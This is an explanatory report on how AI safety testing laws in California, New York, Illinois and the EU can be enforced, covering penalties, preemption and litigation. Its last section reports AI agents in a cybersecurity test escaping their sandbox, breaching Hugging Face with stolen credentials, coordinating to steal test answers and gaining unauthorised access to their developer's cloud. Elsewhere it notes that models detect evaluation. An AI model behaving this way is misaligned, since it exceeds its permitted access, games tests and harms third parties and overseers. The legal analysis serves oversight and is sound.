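# Enforcing and verifying compliance with AI safety testing laws

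## What testing laws require and what a regulator must establish

AI safety testing laws require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to assess whether those models could cause very serious harm, and to publish or file an account of what they found. The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws since 2024. Under all four, the company chooses the tests, runs them and writes the account, and the regulator ordinarily receives only that account. To enforce these laws, a regulator must therefore find out whether the account is true and whether the testing behind it was sound.

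The American statutes apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They address catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

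In a dangerous-capability assessment, testers try to find out beforehand whether a model could do such things. They give it tasks that stand in for the real harm, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network, and compare its performance with a threshold. The developer's safety framework lists its thresholds and the safeguards that follow when a model crosses one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google, which set its own thresholds and judged the result itself. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought it possible that revisions in the following months would reach a second threshold, at which a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

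### Who must do what

New York adopted most of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act before it took effect, and the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same ten sections. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU AI Act uses different terms. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on a model's capabilities and reach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the testing provision. These providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose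 AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| Law | Whom it binds | What the developer must assess | Who receives the account | Who enforces | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with group revenue above $500 million ("large frontier developers") | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use, under the developer's own framework | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
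| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the office for registration failures | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | Same, with a yearly independent audit of compliance | The public; the state emergency management agency; Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency for registration failures | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
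| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Systemic risks at Union level, by evaluation and adversarial testing that reflect the state of the art | European Commission, through its AI Office | European Commission | 2 August 2025 |

The American statutes require developers to summarise their safety assessments. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then keep the unredacted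 information for five years. SB 53 has no matching rule for test records, so a developer could comply with the retention clause without keeping any record of the test runs behind its summary.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

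### Three ways to fail

A developer may not have done the test, may have done it badly, or may have reported it falsely. An investigator needs different evidence for each.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, then skips the test for one model. The proof would be the commitment, the release date and the absence of any logs, results file or employee who ran the test. Outsiders would find the violation hard to detect, since a company can write a summary of a test it never ran, but a regulator with the company's records could establish whether the test took place. The case is harder if the company tested an early version of the model and released a later one. SB 53 leaves it to the developer's framework to explain how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need fresh disclosure, and whether a required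 test was missed may depend on that explanation.

To establish false reporting, a regulator must compare what the company knew with what it published. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and forbids large developers to misstate their compliance with their frameworks. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The investigator therefore needs the internal test result, and usually also the drafts and messages that show what the people who approved the public version had seen.

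Bad testing is the hardest of the three to prove, because the evidence concerns something that did not happen. A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model is unable to do it, or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing power that bring out what a model can do). Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect that they are being evaluated, which could lead a test to understate the harm they would do in use. The results file looks the same in every case. To tell the explanations apart, a regulator needs the version of the model that the company tested and a better test to run on it.

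The regulator then needs a basis for saying that the company should have run the better test. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do. Models have improved a great deal since then, and better tests exist, but a court would still ask which of them the developer was required to use. A company that ran a weak test, believed the result and published it accurately has neither skipped the test nor lied about it. Whether it has broken any law depends on what determines the specific requirements of its duty to test.

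### A company's own framework or an outside standard

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use, and one that omits any of them does not comply. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the approach is its own choice. The act sets no threshold, specifies no test and does not require anyone to hire an assessor. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the act "vague" on safety and on accountability for similar reasons, noting that it mandates neither adversarial testing nor an independent audit.

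Developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that makes more specific commitments is easier to sue. Suppose one company's framework says it will rigorously evaluate biological risk before each release. Another's says it will run a named set of tasks with web access and a hundred attempts at each, and have an outside virologist review the transcripts. Both then run the same test with only ten attempts at each task and no web access. To prove a violation by the second company, a prosecutor would need little more than the framework and the test logs. In a case against the first, experts would have to argue about what "rigorously" means. A developer that has been too specific can also amend its framework without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

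New York's version is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, and the new office may make rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Attorney General has no equivalent power. The final bill dropped a rulemaking power for the Attorney General and instead left the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

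Article 55 of the EU AI Act holds providers to an external standard. They must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing. A provider that followed its own plan can still be in breach if the plan was poor. But to prove a breach, the Commission has to establish what the state of the art was when the test was run. Where no standardised protocol exists for a risk, it will face the same scientific disagreement that a vague framework would cause in California.

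A duty on developers to follow their own frameworks seems adequate for dealing with a skipped test or a false report, and it lets the regulator avoid scientific disputes. It does not work against a developer whose framework promises little, because that developer can comply by doing little. Only an external standard covers that case, but a violation is much harder to prove.

The Illinois audit does not change this, although it helps in other ways. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as the first such mandate in the United States, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it a move from transparency to verification. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. This adds a second check on whether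 the company kept its own commitments. If those commitments were undemanding, a company can receive a clean audit report even though its testing is weak.

### "Trust but verify"

California's reliance on company frameworks was deliberate. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and asked three academics and policy researchers to help the state develop an alternative. This led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which based its principles on "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, so the state should draw on that expertise, require disclosure, and have an independent party check developers' claims.

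The argument for checking relies largely on two historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they conclude that transparency alone is insufficient because a company can distort public understanding even when evidence exists.

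The cases are about false reporting, so they support that conclusion there but are a weaker guide to bad testing. The cigarette and oil companies had done good research and withheld it, so litigation could eventually uncover it. If an AI developer never ran a thorough test, there would be no such research to uncover.

Sources disagree about how much verification SB 53 retained. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group arguing against a weak national rule, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their commitments but provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", leaving enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes the law more favourably, as trusting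 companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Several contributors to that study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, which all have a stake in the answer.

The critics are right on the narrow point that SB 53, as enacted in 2025, does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the results behind a developer's internal-use summary or test a model. The office must only review incident reports and set up a confidential channel for those summaries. Any power the Attorney General has to demand information must come from other California law. SB 53 does help others verify compliance, because it requires developers to publish commitments, protects employees who report problems and bans misleading statements. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California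 will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### From breach to penalty

Enforcing a testing duty takes four steps, and a failure at any of them stops the case.

The regulator must first detect a problem. It can compare a transparency report with the framework, and it may receive incident reports from the developer or the public, or disclosures from employees. These channels are better at revealing a missing test or an accident than a poor test that nobody inside the company considered inadequate.

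The American laws differ most on access to evidence. An Illinois auditor will be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to review them at the developer's premises and may forbid copying. State officials have less access than the auditor, and receive the auditor's report with the developer's redactions.

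To prove a violation, a regulator must compare the evidence with a standard. The case may fail if either the framework was vague or the developer kept no logs.

The last step is the sanction. In the three states, only the Attorney General can sue for breach of the testing duties. The civil penalties are capped, and the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model is also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under those clauses for doing so.

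## What California and New York law lets a state charge

California's SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer for four violations: failing to publish or transmit a document the act requires, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General may sue. New York adopted the same four violations and set a higher cap for repeat offences. Bad testing is not itself a violation, so a prosecutor who thinks a company tested a model badly has to prove one of the four.

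### The four charges in SB 53

Failing to produce a required document is the easiest violation to prove. The Attorney General has to show that the act required the document, that the deadline had passed, and that the developer produced nothing or produced something that was not "compliant". The charge covers the framework, any amended framework and its justification, the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and the periodic summary of internal-use assessments. It also covers incomplete documents, since they are not compliant. For example, a developer would be in breach if its transparency report gave the results of an assessment but omitted the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, even if everything in the report were true.

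A developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than development or evaluation. A company that keeps a model to itself has to submit only the periodic summary to the Office of Emergency Services. That summary covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk, which seems to imply that an assessment exists. A company that made no assessment could argue that it had nothing to summarise, and the Attorney General would have to charge it with breaking its framework instead.

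For a false statement, the Attorney General must prove that the developer made the statement, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The statement must be about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework, so a false claim about a model's accuracy or political neutrality would not count. The act does not require proof that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. It also does not limit the charge to documents published under the act, so a blog post or testimony to a legislative committee could count.

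The good-faith defence requires a company's statement to have been both honest and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, but a software fault in the test it relied on cut off most of the model's answers. If nobody noticed the fault and the company made the usual checks, the defence probably succeeds. If an engineer reported the fault a week before the announcement and the executives never read the message, they may have believed what they published, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable. The act does not specify which side must prove good faith. The defence covers more conduct while testing practice is unsettled, because a company that used a weak method can point out that its competitors used the same one.

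Whether a developer failed to report an incident depends mostly on dates. The Attorney General must show that an event met the statutory definition, that the developer discovered it, and that 15 days passed without a report. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because these deadlines run from discovery, a company could argue that it saw only odd behaviour at first and discovered a critical safety incident six weeks later, when its investigation ended. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated SB 53, so California can still penalize it.

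To prove that a developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General must show what the framework committed the developer to at the time, that the commitment covered the model in question, and that the developer departed from it. Good faith is no defence to this charge, because the Legislature attached that exception only to the ban on false statements, so a developer that honestly forgot a test it had promised is still liable. The departure does not have to be material, though a trivial one would presumably bring a small penalty.

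The act does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer skips a promised test on three models and then describes each as fully tested, the Attorney General could count three breaches of the framework and three false statements, for a maximum of $6 million. The company would reply that it made a single mistake, which should count as one violation.

### A promise to test "where appropriate"

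Suppose one company writes in its framework that it will evaluate new models for biological risk "where appropriate". A second company writes that it will run a named virology test before every release, on the version it intends to release. Each then releases a model without testing it for biological risk.

The Attorney General could prove from documents alone that a company broke the named promise. He would have to prove that an evaluation was appropriate to charge the company that wrote "where appropriate", and the framework contains no criterion for that. The company could answer that the model was a small revision of one it had already tested, or that its staff thought biological capability was unlikely to have changed. The charge would probably fail unless internal messages showed that the staff thought otherwise.

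He could argue that the vague framework never complied with the law. A developer must describe how it approaches defining and assessing its capability thresholds, and a phrase that leaves everything to later judgment hardly describes an approach. But a company can meet a duty to describe its approach with a page of generalities, and courts may be reluctant to decide how much detail is enough. He has a better chance if the company has publicly claimed more than the framework does. If the chief executive falsely tells an interviewer that the company tests every model for biological risk, the framework's vague wording no longer protects the company.

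Lawyers for the company that made the clear promise would sensibly advise it to add the word "ordinarily" to the promise, or to name the test only in an internal procedure, which the company can change without telling anyone. The company might keep running the test, but the state could no longer hold it to a public commitment to do so.

The 30-day rule on amendments makes this easier, because a developer does not have to publish a change before making it. It could drop a test on the morning of a release and publish the new text four weeks later. The act does not settle which version binds the company in between. But leaving the old version on its website after the company had stopped following it would look very much like a misleading statement about compliance.

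### New York's amended act

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments that replaced the original Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the framework duties in California and New York as identical. Frameworks in both states must cover the same ten subjects, but New York's requirement to describe them "in detail" should make a promise to test "where appropriate" easier to attack there. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes other provisions as a marked departure from California's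 law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for the four main violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who sues | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private right of action |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
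| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | Required, with a penalty of $1,000 a day |
| Rule-making | Office of Emergency Services, to recognise equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | Office in the Department of Financial Services, to implement the act |

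New York's deadline for reporting incidents leaves companies less room than California's to dispute when they discovered an incident. A company that has the relevant facts cannot delay its report simply by postponing a formal finding.

The effect of the higher cap depends on what counts as a "subsequent" violation. If the Attorney General proves ten violations in one lawsuit, the maximum is $28 million if the last nine are subsequent, but $10 million if a violation becomes subsequent only after an earlier judgment. The text that the New York State Senate published does not resolve this. The text does preserve a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, but that argument is of little use against a charge of failing to publish a document, because the charge does not require harm.

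The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, implements the act. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rule-making and enforcement authority as broad, which is a fair description of the rule-making power. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, including the filing of frameworks and of information after an incident. It could plausibly use this power to define "in detail", and so require developers to name their tests. It is less clear that it could prescribe the tests, since the act requires developers to describe and follow their own protocols.

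The office's power to punish is much narrower. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. After notice and a hearing, the office may fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it, and may recover unpaid costs. The office depends on the Attorney General to punish the four main violations, and it must consider sending her the incident reports and internal-use summaries it receives.

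Registration resembles a licence, but the act gives DIGIT no express power to refuse or revoke it. The statement identifies the developer, its offices, its major owners and three people who can answer official inquiries. It must also contain "all the information required by the office", which may allow DIGIT to ask for more than these items. A developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported facts change.

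New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Developers can already register through an online portal, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Neither she nor DIGIT can have penalised a violation yet, because the act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

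### Redactions and investigative powers

Both states allow only necessary redactions, but the permitted grounds could cover most of the important details in an account of dangerous-capability testing. A developer could plausibly withhold the biological tasks to protect public safety, its elicitation methods to protect trade secrets, and weaknesses in its safeguards to protect cybersecurity. Readers might see only a statement that the model scored below the threshold, with no way to judge how hard the testers tried. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and no official has to approve them.

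An unnecessary redaction would arguably make the document non-compliant and expose the developer to a penalty. But the Attorney General cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text. The right to redact applies when a developer "publishes documents" under the act, and it does not entitle the developer to withhold the same passages from an investigator. The public has no similar way to see the confidential filings, because both states exempt incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments from their public-records laws.

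An attorney general's main tool before suing is the investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents, written answers or testimony. This power comes from general state law, not SB 53. An investigator could use it to obtain the unredacted framework, the test logs and the drafts of a transparency report. A company can claim legal privilege or ask for confidentiality, and if it refuses to comply, the state must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 and later complained that the company had supplied little beyond public material and redacted messages.

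Both acts leave duties and remedies under other law intact, so each state's attorney general can also bring claims under other laws. California's suit against OpenAI, for instance, rests on claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Other law matters most when a state wants a remedy other than money. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a civil penalty, so an attorney general who wanted a court to order a company to repeat a test would need a different legal basis.

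New York's deceptive-practices statute, a general consumer law, ordinarily requires the Attorney General to notify a company by certified mail and let it respond in writing before she sues. A bill on the New York State Senate's website changes the response period from five business days to ten calendar days. The RAISE Act requires no such notice before a suit over its four main violations.

### Federal attempts to override state law

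Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes the main objection, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order itself repeals nothing. It directs federal lawyers to sue, and SB 53 remains enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

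The litigation has not yet settled much. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC answered that the agency had no power to preempt state law. In October the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force with a wider remit than its earlier task force, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes. The new task force took over the earlier one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so the threat of federal suits remains.

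Congress could override the state laws directly but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When supporters tried to add preemption to a defence bill later that year, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* reports their argument that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones as risks emerge.

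Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with disclosure and incident reporting. The bill's effect on them would depend largely on whether "new" covers laws already in force.

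On 19 November Trahan proposed making this clause a floor, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. If Congress required incident reports within five days, for example, California's 15-day deadline would presumably be overridden, while New York's 72-hour deadline would stand. There would still be disputes about what counts as more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version.

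Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objecting to a three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's point about small firms is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their penalties for the four main violations apply only to groups with revenue above $500 million. His objection to inconsistency is stronger, because a single incident can trigger a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in another.

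SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that buys a model could therefore override a particular duty through a contract term, without a new statute.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The closest constitutional test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak and taking its trade secrets. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the suit worth following because its arguments could matter beyond that modest law.

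Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case proceeded. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The trade-secret argument looks even weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

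xAI's free-speech argument is harder to dismiss. The company wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test of a restriction on speech. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy, because he regarded the disclosures as commercial speech. He reasoned, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that AB 2013 gives people information they need to choose between models. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* notes that he thus accepted California's own case for the law.

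That reasoning covers some SB 53 documents better than others. A transparency report accompanies a product and may well influence customers. A framework deals largely with harm to people who never chose the product. A developer could also object that describing catastrophic risk requires contested judgments, unlike listing datasets, which requires only facts. The internal-use summary goes confidentially to a state office, so it doesn't inform customers. California would probably have to defend these duties on grounds of public safety as well as consumer choice.

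xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected to rule before the end of 2026. Several groups filed briefs on California's side, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* offers a free-speech argument in favour of disclosure. A few companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and transparency laws help people to make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers. If the court accepted that broader view, it would support SB 53 more directly than Bernal's reasoning does.

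A defeat for California would affect the four charges differently. States have long punished companies for deceiving the public, so the ban on false statements is probably safe. The framework charge penalises a failure to act, such as skipping a test, and does not on its face restrict speech. But the state compels the developer to write and publish that framework. If a court struck down the duty to publish one, a developer could withdraw its framework and leave the Attorney General with no commitments to enforce.

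## State enforcement in 2026 and California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta began preparing to enforce California's AI laws before SB 53 took effect. By November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over incidents that arose while the company was testing its models, but he brought the case under general consumer and nuisance law.

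### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

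The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment that SB 53 had made binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, not that it had skipped an assessment.

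OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

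To win, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court of the Midas Project's reading of the framework or, failing that, prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which even OpenAI could not measure directly. The timing helps him a little, because OpenAI published its narrower reading only when it released a model that the broader reading would have covered. If the narrower reading materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the amended framework with a justification, and a passage in a system card hardly meets that requirement.

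Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are models equipped with tools to carry out long tasks on their own. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had placed them in a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

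OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. The agents escaped from the sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to the test.

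The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected it and shut it down alone, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August was in some ways more damaging than the first disclosure. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models had pursued aims OpenAI did not intend and that better security alone would not have solved the problem. Axios reported that agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems.

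Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, the same safeguards the Midas Project had said were missing. The attack came within months of the February dispute over whether OpenAI had to apply those safeguards, and it shows that the risk they address is real. It doesn't prove that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly, since it involved different models.

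### Why the attack fell outside the reporting duty

A developer must report an event to California's Office of Emergency Services only if it is a "critical safety incident". The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has four categories.

| Category | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
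| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but far below the act's thresholds for casualties and property damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

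LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the first three categories did not apply. It called the $1 billion damage threshold an exceptionally high bar for a low-cost reporting requirement, and said governments would presumably want the information before mass harm occurred. It thought the breach might meet one or more elements of the fourth category, but doubted that the category as a whole applied.

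Deception of the developer is probably the hardest element to satisfy. Agents that exploit a software flaw to leave a sandbox have subverted their developer's controls, but they have not obviously deceived anyone. Using stolen credentials is closer to deception because it involves posing as an authorised user. But the agents deceived Hugging Face's systems, and SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. The Attorney General would do better to rely on the agents' conduct inside OpenAI's network, or on any evidence that they hid their plans from OpenAI's monitors.

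The exclusion for tests gives OpenAI limited protection because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's controls, while ExploitGym prompts a model to attack computer systems. To argue that catastrophic risk materially increased, a regulator could quote OpenAI's own report, which described the agents' capabilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

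State officials did not pursue the argument. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it does not bind a court.

The Legislature had created this gap knowingly. An earlier version of SB 53 covered a wider range of incidents, but legislators narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm" to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped independent audits and moved risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure to confidential summaries. A narrow definition spares developers and a small state office from handling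 many trivial reports. But it fits badly with the Legislature's finding, in the first section of the act, that timely reports let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, because a capability has already emerged by the time an incident injures someone.

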